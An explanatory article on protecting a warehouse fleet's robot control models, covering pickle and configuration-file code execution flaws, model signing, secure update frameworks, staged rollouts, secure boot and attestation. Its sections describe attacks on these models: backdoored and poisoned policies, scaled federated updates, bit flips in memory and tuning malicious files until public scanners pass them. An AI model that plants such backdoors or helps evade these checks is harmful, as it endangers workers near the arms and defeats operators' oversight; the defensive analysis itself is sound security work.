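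Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk and rebuilding them later, stores instructions along with the data, such as "make a list", "put these numbers in it" and "call this function". The loader carries them out in order. Ordinary model files use function calls to rebuild their blocks of weights, but the instructions can name almost any function on the computer, including one that runs system commands. An attacker can therefore write a file that runs their code during loading, with all the permissions of the program that opened it. The same file can still produce a working policy, so the user may notice nothing. Resecurity's *CVE-2026-25874 Hugging Face LeRobot Unauthenticated RCE via Pickle Deserialization* contrasts pickle with passive formats such as JSON, which only describe data.

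Hugging Face created safetensors as a safer format for weights. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The file contains no code for the loader to run. Teams that use LeRobot have little reason to store weights any other way. According to Hugging Face, since version 0.6.0 the library has saved even models trained across several graphics cards as a single safetensors file.

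Safetensors protects the computer that loads the weights, but a backdoored policy behaves the same in either format.

### The LeRobot vulnerability

LeRobot also used pickle for network messages. When the policy runs on a separate server, a client program on the robot sends it observations and receives actions (Hugging Face, *Asynchronous Robot Inference*). Trossen Robotics, which makes robot arms, recommends this setup for slow VLAs in its guide *Async Inference*.

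In versions up to 0.5.1, both programs unpickled whatever they received, and the connection between them had no login or encryption. According to NIST, the US standards agency, anyone who could reach either program over the network could run code on its computer. In the warehouse, an attacker who took over such a server could send the arms any actions they liked. This could happen even if every policy file had a valid signature, because the malicious data would arrive in a message.

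The vulnerability's official number is CVE-2026-25874. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates it 9.3 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the standard severity scale, CVSS, and 9.8 under version 3. Both scores count as critical and differ because the two versions use different formulas. For a robot, 9.3 may be too low, because the official record, MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), assumes no effect on systems beyond the attacked one and leaves the optional safety field undefined. The record also includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that a demonstration of the attack exists, that attackers could automate the attack, and that it gives them total control.

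The Hacker News reports that a researcher known as chenpinji told LeRobot's maintainers about the flaw in December 2025. They acknowledged the risk in January and said the code needed to be almost entirely rewritten. Valentin Lobstein of the security firm VulnCheck found the flaw independently and confirmed it in version 0.4.3. He pointed out that the company behind safetensors had used pickle in its own robotics library, with comments in the code that silenced a security tool's warnings. LeRobot's technical lead, Steven Palma, said it had mainly been a research and prototyping tool, so deployment security had not been a strong focus.

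VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* said a fix was planned for version 0.6.0. Hugging Face released that version on 7 July 2026, but its announcement does not mention the fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry last changed on 16 July, lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version and lists no fixed version. This is weak evidence that 0.6.0 is safe, because the 0.5.1 limit dates from April, before 0.6.0 existed. Hugging Face's November package description for version 0.7.0 does not mention the flaw either.

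The fix may well have shipped, but the company should check the server code of the version it plans to install. Until it has checked, it should let only programs on the same computer reach the server, as the example in Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference* does. That tutorial also describes a weakness that removing pickle would not fix. The server starts without a policy, and the client tells it which one to load. If strangers can connect, they may be able to choose the policy, so the company should change the server to load only policies with a valid company signature.

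### Code hidden in configuration files

In several libraries, the contents of a model's configuration files have caused code to run. One was Transformers, which Trossen lists as a requirement for π0 and related VLAs. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* describes how a malicious configuration file could run code even when the user had disabled code from model repositories. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2 on computers that also had the "kernels" package. SC Media gives an estimate of 232 million downloads over six months, but one user or automated system can account for many of them.

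Hugging Face fixed that flaw in version 5.3.0. A milder flaw affects versions up to 5.8.1, according to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026). The library saves a Python file from the model's repository before asking the user's permission, but does not run it without that permission.

Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for models that generate images, video and audio, contacted a model's repository twice but checked for unapproved code only the first time (The Hacker News, *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code*, 2026). An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could get code past the check. Hugging Face fixed this flaw and two related ones in version 0.38.0, released in May 2026.

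TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* reports that Palo Alto Networks found similar mistakes in three libraries, published by Apple, Salesforce and NVIDIA, that ran code hidden in a model's metadata. The developers had fixed all three libraries by the end of July 2025. As of December 2025, Palo Alto Networks knew of no attacks that had used these flaws.

The warehouse company can avoid much of this risk by treating a downloaded model as an untrusted program. It downloads the model once and opens it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys. It then records the hashes and loads only from its own copy, with no connection to the repository. This also prevents the kind of switch possible with Diffusers. If the policy needs code from its publisher, an engineer reviews that code and adds it to the policy bundle.

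### What scanners can catch

A model scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them. Some scanners look for functions known to be dangerous, so they miss any harmful function that nobody has listed. Fickling, a tool from the security firm Trail of Bits, instead flags any import that isn't on a list of permitted ones. This should catch more new attacks, but it also blocks harmless files that use an unusual function. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) says that users can add exceptions for files they are sure are safe, and that false alarms should decline as the firm extends the list. Each addition also gives attackers another function to use.

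No good general figure exists for the share of malicious files that scanners catch. A test on known malicious files mostly measures how well a scanner recognises old attacks. An attacker can run a public scanner on a new malicious file and keep changing the file until it passes, so a clean result is weak evidence that a file is safe if a capable attacker could have supplied it.

Trail of Bits itself advises developers to avoid pickle if they can. Scanning makes sense for a website that hosts thousands of other people's models. The warehouse company has one base model and a few adapters, so it can convert any pickle files to safetensors on an isolated machine and erase the machine afterwards. Even a perfect pickle scanner would miss any backdoor in the weights and the Transformers flaw, which was in how the library read a configuration file.

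### Signing step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a standard for signing models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has used it since March 2025 for all of its own models in NGC, its online catalogue. For the warehouse, signing and checking would work as follows:

1. A program hashes every file in the policy bundle.
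2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the *manifest*.
3. The signing system signs the manifest with the private key and stores the signature in a separate file, so the policy files stay unchanged.
4. Before anyone uses the policy, a checking program verifies the signature with the public key, hashes every file again and compares the results with the manifest. It rejects the bundle if a file is missing, altered or not on the list.

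If someone edits the mean in the scaling file, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest. If they also edit the manifest, its signature is no longer valid. If the company signed each file separately instead, an attacker could combine the weights from version 14 with the scaling file from version 9. Both signatures would be valid, although nobody had tested the two files together.

Google, which helped develop the open-source signing software, recommends checking a model's signature whenever the model passes from one stage to the next, including when someone uploads it to a store, chooses it for an application or uses it as the starting point for more training. If the publisher signs its releases, the warehouse company should therefore verify the base model before fine-tuning it. The checking program should read the same local copy that the robot software will load, or someone could swap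 the files after the check.

NVIDIA tells users to download its public certificate, which contains the public key, from its own servers. An attacker who controlled both the catalogue and the certificate page could replace the model, signature and certificate together. It is safer to get the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep a copy. NVIDIA recommends checking the hash of the verification tool.

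A policy that was backdoored before signing can still have a valid signature. Google says that signing gives users a guarantee only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. NVIDIA signs its models after training, just before publication.

### Who holds the signing key

Anyone who can use the company's signing key can put a policy on all 200 arms. The OpenSSF standard supports both long-lived keys that a company manages itself and temporary keys tied to an identity.

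A company that manages its own private signing key can keep it in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures but is designed never to release the key. Someone who breaks into the build server may still be able to request signatures, but can't copy the key and go on using it elsewhere. The company can set the device to require two people's approval for each signature. The company also needs a backup device in another building, because if the only copy of the key is lost, the robots will reject every future update.

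*Sigstore*, a free set of signing tools, removes the need to look after a long-lived key. A developer or an automated build system logs in through an identity provider, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links that identity to a temporary key. It records the signature in a searchable public log. Whoever checks the file specifies which identity should have signed it.

Hugging Face publishes LeRobot in a similar way. It used GitHub's automated build service to sign the version 0.7.0 package, and the signature is recorded in a public log. The signature lets a user confirm where the package came from, but not whether it still has the pickle flaw. PyPI, the index that distributes the package, warns that it can't guarantee the security of anything it hosts.

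| | Key in a hardware module | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needs | Access to the signing system and its approvers | Control of the approved account or build system |
| How the company notices misuse | Its own signing records | The public log, if somebody watches it |
| What outsiders can see | Nothing, unless the company publishes it | The signer's identity, the file's hash and the time |
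| Main upkeep | Devices, backups and replacement of old keys | Account security and log monitoring |

Google recommends Sigstore as the default for signing models. Sigstore records signatures in a public log, so if a publisher signed two different versions and gave them to different customers, both signatures would appear there and somebody could notice them. The log wouldn't prevent the publisher from doing this, so Google's claim that it ensures all users get the exact same model is too strong.

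Sigstore is probably the better choice for a model that strangers will download, since nobody has to distribute a public key and outsiders can spot unexpected signatures. The warehouse company deploys only to its own robots and may not want competitors to see how often it releases a policy, so a hardware key with two approvers suits it better. The company should still copy every signing record to a separate system that the approvers cannot edit.

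### A manifest for 200 robots

The company's manifest might look like the table below. The hashes are invented and shortened. For each entry, the last column gives an edit that could go unnoticed if the company left that entry out.

| Entry | Example | What someone could do if it were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6 GB safetensors file, hash 4be1… | Replace the policy with a backdoored one |
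| Adapter | Shelf-picking adapter, hash a07c… | Swap in a backdoored adapter while the large model still matches |
| Input scaling | Scaling file, hash 19d3… | Change the mean distance from 2.0 m to 1.0 m |
| Configuration | Loading settings and any required code, hash e852… | Make the software load different scaling values |
| Action limits | At most 0.5 m/s near people, hash 70bf… | Raise the limit to 1.5 m/s |
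| Reward | Reviewed program with w = 5, hash c316… | Pass off a policy trained with w = 3 as one trained with the reviewed reward |
| Test report | Report on these exact files, hash 8d94… | Attach the report of an earlier policy that passed |
| Robot model | Arm type and camera layout | Install the policy on an arm with a longer reach |
| Version number | 14 | Present version 9, which has a known flaw, as the latest release |

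The robots need the weights, adapter, scaling, configuration and action limits to run, so they can hash those files themselves. The reward program and test report can stay at the company. Before signing, the release system should check that the reward hash matches the one in the checkpoint's provenance record. If an engineer just typed the hash in, the signature would show only that the company had approved it, and training might have used another reward.

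The test report has to identify the bundle that the testers used, and the manifest has to contain the report's hash, so each seems to have to be finished before the other. The company can solve this by making a shorter list of only the files that robots run. The hash of that list goes into the report, and the report's hash then goes into the full manifest, which the company signs.

The OpenSSF format can include extra details, such as a version number, under the same signature. Verifying the signature shows that nobody has changed these details, but the robot's software must also act on them. It must refuse a policy meant for another arm and have rules for old and expired versions.

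### Choosing a signature algorithm

Most signatures today rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key for an elliptic-curve signature from the public key. An attacker could then sign policies that every robot would accept as genuine. No such computer exists yet, but newer post-quantum algorithms are designed to resist one.

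On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had told it about discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use. The agency told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to its recommended standards, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. It asked operators of national security systems to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust. These operators should also isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

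The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director also issued a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems. The two messages are compatible, since replacing cryptography takes years and has to begin before an attack is practical. Officials in the US and elsewhere want the upgrade finished by 2031, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

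The public still knows little about the discovery behind the NSA's warning. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical method that quantum computers could use even against post-quantum encryption, and said it allowed no practical attack at present. But a US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different finding, and declined to say which companies had reported it. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had been briefed and could not yet share all the details. It is therefore too early to conclude that any particular signature algorithm is broken.

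The US standards for post-quantum signatures include ML-DSA, which relies on problems about grids of points called lattices, and SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. Their keys and signatures compare with those of Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve algorithm, as follows:

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | Designed to resist quantum attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | No |
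| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | Yes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Yes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | Yes |

The extra size hardly matters for a policy, because even the largest signature in the table is only about a millionth of the size of the 6 GB bundle. It can matter for the small chip that checks a robot's first start-up program, because that chip may have little memory. The chip may also not support the new algorithms. The SHA-256 hashes in the manifest can stay, because known quantum attacks weaken hash functions much less than they weaken elliptic curves.

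For now, the company's safest option is to sign each manifest with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA and have the robots require both signatures. An attacker would then have to break both algorithms, which also protects the fleet if someone finds a flaw in ML-DSA, the newer of the two. Before it buys more equipment, the company should check that the signing software, the hardware module and the robots all support this.

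The NSA's order of priorities makes sense for robots too. An attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it years later, but a signature forged in 2035 can't change what a robot installed in 2026. However, the robot may still be working in 2035 and could accept the forgery. If its start-up chip can check only elliptic-curve signatures, updating the policy software won't fix that, and the company may have to replace the chip or retire the robot.

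## Delivering policy updates to a fleet

Version 9 of the warehouse company's policy has a known flaw. The company signed it before anyone found the flaw, and the signature is still valid because the file has not changed. If the robots install any policy with a valid signature, anyone who can answer their update requests can give them version 9 again.

### Attacks that use genuine files

A rollback attack replaces a newer release with an older one, while a freeze attack keeps a device on the release it already has. For example, if the company releases version 15 to fix a fault in version 14, an attacker who controls the network connection can keep presenting version 14 as the latest release. A robot that checks only signatures can't detect that it is missing an update.

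In a mix-and-match attack, the device receives genuine files that don't belong together. The signed manifest prevents this within the policy bundle, but not between the bundle and the robots' other software. If version 15 of the policy moves the arm faster and relies on a new safety filter to slow it near people, running it with the old filter is dangerous. An attacker can get the same result by letting the new policy through but blocking the new filter. Uptane, a standard for securing vehicle software updates, calls this partial bundle installation.

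None of these attacks requires a stolen signing key. But if the key is stored on the update server, an attacker who takes over the server can sign their own policy.

### Separate keys for separate decisions

Work on The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel had found security flaws in all popular Linux package managers. Its design assumes that thieves will steal some keys, so it divides the signing among four roles:

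- *Root* states which keys are valid for every role.
- *Targets* lists the name, size and hash of each approved file.
- *Snapshot* lists the current version of every targets list, so that a device can reject combinations that were never current together.
- *Timestamp* gives the hash of the latest snapshot and expires soon.

A program has to renew the timestamp constantly, so the timestamp key must be online, meaning on a connected server where programs can use it automatically. Online keys are the most likely to be stolen, so the specification forbids them for any role that decides which files a device may install. The root and targets keys can stay offline, for instance in a safe.

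A threshold protects the offline keys further. Suppose three approvers each hold a targets key, and the robots require signatures from any two. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

The company can also keep releasing policies if one approver loses a key. But the calculation fails if all three keys are in the same drawer. *PEP 458*, a plan for protecting Python's public package index, similarly argues that using several online keys adds little protection, because an attacker who takes over the server would presumably get all of them.

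Every signed list has an expiry date and a version number. The expiry date limits a freeze attack, because a robot that receives only old lists will eventually detect that they have expired. The version number prevents a rollback, because the robot stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any lower one. An attacker who can sign lists may exploit this check by issuing an enormous version number, so that robots reject every later genuine release as old. The Update Framework's *Security* calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover, the company replaces the stolen keys and the robots delete the affected lists.

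Expiry dates don't protect a robot if an attacker controls its clock. The attacker can set the clock back to make expired lists look current, or set it forward to make every list look expired, which blocks all updates. Uptane advises against taking the time from GPS because attackers commonly fake civilian GPS signals.

### One release, step by step

Uptane adds a second repository. The Image repository holds the approved files, and people sign its targets list with offline keys. The Director repository is an automated service that sends each vehicle installation instructions signed with online keys. It also keeps an inventory of the vehicles, their computers and the software on each computer. A vehicle's main computer installs a file only if the signed descriptions of it from both repositories match.

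Uptane covers ground vehicles but suggests that the design could also suit connected devices and autonomous aircraft. The warehouse company could adapt it as follows to deliver version 15:

1. Two of the three approvers sign an entry in the Image repository's targets list. It contains the bundle's name, size and hash, the arm model it suits, and a release counter of 15. The repository then issues a new snapshot and timestamp.
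2. Robot 37 sends the Director a report, signed with its own key, that it runs version 14. The report contains a number that changes each time, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
3. The Director checks the report against its inventory, chooses version 15, and signs an instruction for robot 37.
4. The robot checks the time and then the Director's root, timestamp, snapshot and targets lists, in that order. It repeats these checks for the Image repository and compares the two descriptions.
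5. It downloads no more data than the listed size, checks the hash, the arm model and the release counter, and installs the bundle while the arm is parked.
6. It reports the result, and the Director updates the inventory.

The inventory also helps the company notice a freeze attack. If robot 37 still reports version 14 two days after it was instructed to update, or stops reporting, the company should find out why.

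The robot accepts a release whose counter equals its current one, so the counter blocks rollbacks only if the company raises it whenever robots must not go back. If version 15 turns out badly, the approvers can re-sign version 14's files with a counter of 16. This is slower than letting the Director choose an old release, but someone who steals only the Director's keys can't do it.

### What each stolen key is worth

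The table combines Python's analysis of stolen keys with Uptane's two repositories. It assumes that the thief can also intercept the robots' update traffic.

| Stolen keys | What the thief can do | What still stops them |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Freeze robots for longer | Expiry of the other lists |
| Snapshot | Nothing alone | The timestamp key |
| Two of three Image targets keys | Sign a malicious policy | Image timestamp and snapshot keys, and the Director |
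| All the Director's online keys | Choose among approved releases, including bad combinations | The approvers' signatures and release counters |
| The Director's online keys and the Image repository's timestamp, snapshot and two targets keys | Install any policy on all 200 robots | Nothing in the update system |
| Enough root keys of one repository | Replace all its other keys | The other repository |
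| One robot's key | Send false reports about that robot | Separate keys on the other robots |

Uptane suggests requiring signatures from five of eight root keys and three of four Image targets keys. The root lists could last a year, while the Director's other lists should expire in about a day. An attacker without a stolen key could then freeze a robot on an old policy for only about a day before the robot noticed.

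The company would weaken this protection if it let the Director automatically approve whatever appears in the Image repository, because a thief who could publish there could then send robots a malicious policy without the Director's keys. Letting small chips, such as a gripper's controller, check only the Director's targets list would also weaken it. Uptane allows this for weak hardware, but a thief with the Director's key could then install malicious software on those chips.

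Python's plan accepts more risk because package developers expect their uploads to be available immediately. The server therefore signs the package lists with an online key, so an attacker who takes over the server can publish malicious packages. A company that releases a robot policy every month or so can wait for two people to sign each release.

Uptane does not protect against a policy poisoned before signing, because it explicitly relies on other safeguards to handle malicious code in a trusted package and attacks on the system that built the package.

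### Failures in real update systems

The Chinese manufacturer Unitree encrypted its robots' updates, but the encryption did not show who had made them. According to the record of CVE-2026-1442 in NVD, the US vulnerability database, an unauthorised person could alter an update and the robot would still trust it. The record lists seven versions of the four-legged Go1 and Go2, but says the flaw appeared to affect everything Unitree offered as of 26 February 2026.

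*CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an advisory from the hacker group AHA!, which assigned the number, reports that Unitree used symmetric encryption for its updates, so the same key encrypts and decrypts a file. The robot derives that key from a value in the update and constants in its update program. Anyone who extracts the constants from one robot can therefore decrypt an update, change it and encrypt it again. The update also contains an MD5 hash, but an attacker can recompute it after changing the file.

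Anyone who had studied the update program could read the updates despite the encryption. If the updates had been signed, the robot would have held only a public key, which cannot be used to make an altered update look genuine.

AHA! rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10. An attacker with access to a robot could overwrite its whole operating system and install a backdoor that survives later updates. But when AHA! published the flaw, there was no publicly documented way to insert an altered update without the owner's knowledge, so the flaw mainly endangers robots that strangers can handle and owners who install files from unofficial sources. AHA! did not notify Unitree before publishing, citing past hostility to such reports. Owners should ask Unitree whether it signs its current updates and whether the robot checks the signature.

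A well-designed update system can also fail because of a programming mistake. Cybersecurity Help, a vulnerability database, records that a Go implementation of The Update Framework checked for rollbacks incorrectly in every role except root, so an attacker could force devices to install older software. The warehouse company should attack its own test robot before relying on the system. It can send the robot version 9, an expired timestamp, a bundle for another arm and a mismatched safety filter, and confirm that the robot rejects and reports all four.

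### A staged release for 200 robots

Uptane recommends testing an update on reserved vehicles before releasing it to the rest. The Director makes this easy because it gives each vehicle its own instructions.

Two trial robots that together make 1,000 picks a day need about 30 days for a 95% chance of meeting a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 picks. The table shows a possible schedule, with the chance that at least one robot has met such a trigger by the end of each stage.

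| Stage | Robots with the new policy | Ordinary release | Urgent fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 2 | 30 days (95%) | 2 days (18%) |
| Early group | 20 | 3 days (99.8%) | 2 days (89%) |
| Half the fleet | 100 | 1 day (over 99.9%) | 1 day (99.9%) |
| Whole fleet | 200 | From day 35 | From day 6 |

Trying a release on two robots for a month limits how often they meet the trigger before staff can react. The whole fleet would make the same 30,000 picks in about seven hours, with the same chance of meeting the trigger. But if staff take a day to notice a dangerous movement and stop the release, the full fleet will meet the trigger about ten more times in that day, while two robots will probably not meet it again.

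The trial robots should work on different shelves and shifts, including the busiest ones, because two robots in a quiet corner may never encounter the situations that cause problems. Even a good trial offers little protection against an attacker who controls the trigger and waits until all 200 robots have the policy.

Urgent fixes call for a shorter trial. Suppose version 14 causes a dangerous movement in one pick out of 10,000 and version 15 corrects it. Under the ordinary schedule, the robots still running version 14 would make about 330 such movements. The urgent schedule cuts this to about 43, but the company knows much less about version 15 when the whole fleet receives it.

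The company can often avoid this choice by reducing the risk from the old policy during the trial. It might halve the arms' permitted speed near people, or stop the affected arms. The speed limit is in the policy bundle, so approvers must sign a new bundle, but the weights stay the same, so testers can concentrate on the limit. A retrained policy needs the full set of tests, even if engineers meant to correct only one movement, because training can change its behaviour in unrelated situations.

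An attacker who steals the Director's keys could bypass the staged rollout by sending a trial version to every robot. To prevent this, the approvers can first sign the release for a hardware identifier that only the trial robots have. After the trial, they sign the same files for the rest of the fleet.

### Robots that keep learning

Some robots also learn after delivery, so their policies change between company releases. An attacker who controls one of these robots may be able to affect the others through the kind of poisoned feedback that Liu and colleagues describe.

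The robots send recordings to the company, including those of workers correcting failed picks, and the company trains the next version of the policy on them. Each robot should sign its recordings with its own key so that the company knows where they came from, although a compromised robot can still sign false recordings.

If every pick enters the training set, one robot supplies 0.5% of the data, and two compromised robots would supply 1%. In simulations that Huang and colleagues reran, poisoning 1% of the data was enough on its own to make robots fail most trials in which the trigger was present. The poisoned data were demonstrations designed to mislead, so the result is only a rough guide to the effect of false logs.

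The share can be much larger if the company trains only on corrections. An uncompromised robot that fails on 5% of its 500 daily picks produces 25 corrections a day. A compromised robot that reports all 500 picks as corrections would supply about 9% of the fleet's corrections. Accepting at most 25 a day from each robot would bring this back to 0.5%, but it would also discard useful data from a robot with genuine problems.

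When a robot fine-tunes its own weights or adapter, their hash no longer matches the one in the signed manifest. The robot should not sign the result itself, because malicious software on the robot could use the same key. It should send the result to the company, which tests it and signs it for that robot alone. With 200 robots, this could mean testing 200 different policies, so the company would probably do better to collect the robots' recordings and train one policy centrally.

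*Merged updates.* In federated learning, each robot trains on its own data and sends only the change in its weights, Δᵢ. A server averages the changes:

new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₂₀₀) / 200

If a server averages policy changes from 200 robots without limiting their size, a compromised robot can multiply the change it wants by 200, and dividing by 200 in the average restores the change to its intended size. The server should therefore shrink any change that exceeds a set size c. One robot can then move the average by at most c/200 per round, though it could still move it by c in total by pushing in the same direction for 200 rounds. The server can also reject changes that differ greatly from the rest, but this may exclude an honest robot that works in an unusual part of the warehouse.

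These limits follow from the arithmetic, but they don't show how large a change it would take to plant a backdoor in a 3-billion-weight policy. That can't be worked out from the attack rates for poisoned demonstrations either.

Anything that changes how a robot turns observations into actions needs a new signature:

| Change | Who should sign it |
|---|---|
| Policy retrained on uploaded logs | Two of three release approvers, after the full tests |
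| Adapter fine-tuned on one robot | The same approvers, for that robot only |
| Policy merged from many robots | The same approvers, never the merging server |
| Recalibrated camera on one robot | A maintenance key limited to calibration files |
| Trial version extended to the fleet | The release approvers, after the trial |

The maintenance key is an example of delegation, which The Update Framework supports by letting the targets role authorise another key to sign only certain files. The approvers should also set a permitted range for each calibration value, since a change of one metre in a distance reading could make an arm brake too late.

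Merging can produce a new policy every night, but the ordinary release takes 34 days to reach the whole fleet. If the company waits for each merged policy to pass through those stages before starting the next, it can release about ten a year.

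## Verifying the policy on the robot

A robot that installed version 15 correctly may be running something else a week later. Maintenance staff can edit the scaling file, malicious software can replace the weights, and an attacker can take out the disk, change its contents and put it back. The robot therefore has to check the policy bundle every time it starts, with some assurance that nobody has altered the checking program.

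### From power-on to the policy

A robot starts up in stages:

1. The processor runs code from its boot ROM, which the chip maker writes once and nobody can change later. This code, together with a hash of the robot maker's public key stored permanently in the chip, is the root of trust.
2. The boot ROM checks the signature of the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system.
3. The bootloader checks the kernel, the core of the operating system.
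4. The kernel starts the robot software from the disk.
5. The robot software loads the policy bundle.

Secure boot often covers only the first three stages. The policy changes with every release, so engineers tend to keep it on a writable part of the disk. A standard Linux kernel does not check the files there, so someone could edit the scaling file and the robot would still pass every secure-boot check.

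Secure boot may also be off. On NVIDIA's Jetson modules, small computers that many robot builders use, it has no effect until the robot maker writes a hash of its own key into the chip. This step is irreversible, so a developer has good reason to put it off and may then forget it. The warehouse company can check this by trying to start a test robot with an unsigned bootloader.

### Verified storage

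The robot software can hash the bundle and compare it with the signed manifest. But if that software is on a writable disk, an attacker can remove the check. A Linux feature called dm-verity prevents this by protecting a whole section of the disk, including the programs on it.

Before release, a program divides the section into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each one. It packs the hashes into further blocks, hashes those, and repeats this until one root hash is left. An earlier stage of start-up checks the signature on the root hash. The kernel then verifies each block when a program reads it, and the read fails if the block has changed.

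The 6 GB bundle has about 1.46 million blocks. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit in a block, and the levels shrink quickly:

1,464,844 → 11,445 → 90 → 1

The hash blocks take up about 47 MB, less than 1% of the bundle. Reading one block of weights requires at most four hash calculations, one for the block and one at each level above it.

A section protected this way is read-only, so the robot can't update it in place. It writes the new bundle to a spare section and switches over at the next restart, which requires storage for two bundles.

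For files that change separately on each robot, such as camera calibration, fs-verity is more convenient because it does the same for a single file on an otherwise writable disk. Somebody with enough privileges can still replace the file, so the loading program must also compare the file's root hash with a signed value. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can make the kernel do this comparison and block files that fail it.

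If the policy runs on a separate server, that server needs the same chain of checks.

### After the check

A program that hashes a file and then reopens it to load it may get different contents the second time. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Anthropic's Claude Desktop, which starts a virtual machine from a disk image on Macs, had a related flaw. According to Rapid7 (2026), the program did not verify the image's contents at the time of use, so malicious software running under the user's account could alter the image once and run again at every later start.

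The robot can close this gap by reading each part of the file only once. It hashes the part, copies it into the network, and lets the arm move only if the final hash is correct. Using dm-verity has the same effect, because the kernel checks the data as it reads them. The loading program should also take all its settings from the bundle and ignore any typed in by hand.

None of this protects the weights once they are in memory. Gao and colleagues disabled a simulated policy with three bit flips, and making those flips in memory would leave the file on disk unchanged. A program with high privileges can write to the policy's memory directly. A program without them might use Rowhammer, which reads some rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Error-correcting memory repairs one flipped bit in each small group, so it should undo three flips scattered among billions of weights,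 but an attacker who can flip several bits in the same group may get past it.

The robot can also hash the weights in memory. Loading software often converts weights to another number format, so the hash of the loaded weights may not match the one in the manifest. The robot therefore needs to compute a reference hash immediately after a verified load and store it where the account that runs the policy can't write.

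If the robot repeats this check every minute, an altered policy runs for 30 seconds on average before the robot detects the change. An arm can hit someone in less than a second, so the check limits how long the altered policy controls the robot but can't prevent the first dangerous movement.

### How long the checks take

At 1 GB/s, hashing 6 GB takes six seconds. Processors with instructions for SHA-256 can reach roughly that speed on one core, while those without them may be several times slower. If the robot hashes the data while reading it from disk, the slower of the two speeds determines the total time. The speeds in the table are illustrative, so the company should time the check on its own robots.

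| Robot computer | Disk speed | Hashing speed | Time for 6 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast disk, hashing instructions | 3 GB/s | 1 GB/s | 6 s |
| Slow built-in storage, hashing instructions | 0.3 GB/s | 1 GB/s | 20 s |
| Fast disk, no hashing instructions | 3 GB/s | 0.25 GB/s | 24 s |

The robot with slow storage needs 20 seconds to load the policy anyway, so checking it adds almost no time. Even at 24 seconds, there is little reason to skip the check when loading, because a robot may load its policy only once a day. A separate check of the whole bundle at boot is unnecessary if the kernel verifies every block as the robot software reads it.

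Checks in memory are harder to schedule because hashing competes with the policy for memory and processor time. An arm that makes 500 picks in an eight-hour day starts one about every 58 seconds. If the slowest picks take 35 seconds, that leaves about 23 seconds, enough for a six-second check while the arm is parked. The scaling values and action limits are small enough for the robot to check before every pick.

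### Proving remotely what a robot runs

The checks described so far run on the robot itself, so the company has to rely on the result the robot reports. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and records what a computer loads, can provide better evidence.

Before each stage of start-up runs the next, it sends the next stage's hash to the TPM. The TPM combines this hash with the value already in one of its registers:

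new value = H(old value followed by the new hash)

H is a hash function. Programs can add to such a register but can't set it to a value of their choice, and it returns to its starting value only when the computer restarts. The final value therefore depends on every item and on their order. Malicious software that starts later can't erase the record of what ran before it. TPMs are slow, so the main processor hashes the 6 GB and sends the TPM only the 32-byte result.

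In remote attestation, the company's server sends robot 37 a fresh random number. The TPM signs this number and its register values with a private key that never leaves the chip. The robot returns the signed values with a list of everything it measured. The server checks the signature with robot 37's public key, recalculates the register values from the list to confirm that they match the signed ones, and compares the list with the approved versions. The random number prevents the robot from reusing an earlier answer.

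The TPM can also release a key only if the registers have approved values. If robots need that key to log in to the company's network, a robot with an altered policy can't connect. The company has to approve the new values before each release, or the update could lock out all 200 robots.

A TPM doesn't stop anything from running, and it records changes in memory only if a program reports them. A correct attestation at 8:00 therefore shows what the robot had loaded by then, but the weights may have changed by noon.

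### Accounts, ports and keys

Someone with *root access*, meaning full administrator rights on a Linux computer, can bypass the checks much more easily. Programs on a robot should have only the permissions they need, a principle known as least privilege, so that a flaw in one program does not immediately give an attacker control of everything else.

| Account | What it can do | What it can't do |
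|---|---|---|
| Running | Read the bundle and sensors, send actions | Change the bundle or install software |
| Updating | Write a new bundle to the spare section | Move the arm or approve a release |
| Debugging | Read logs and run tests on one robot for a few hours | Change the bundle or log in to other robots |

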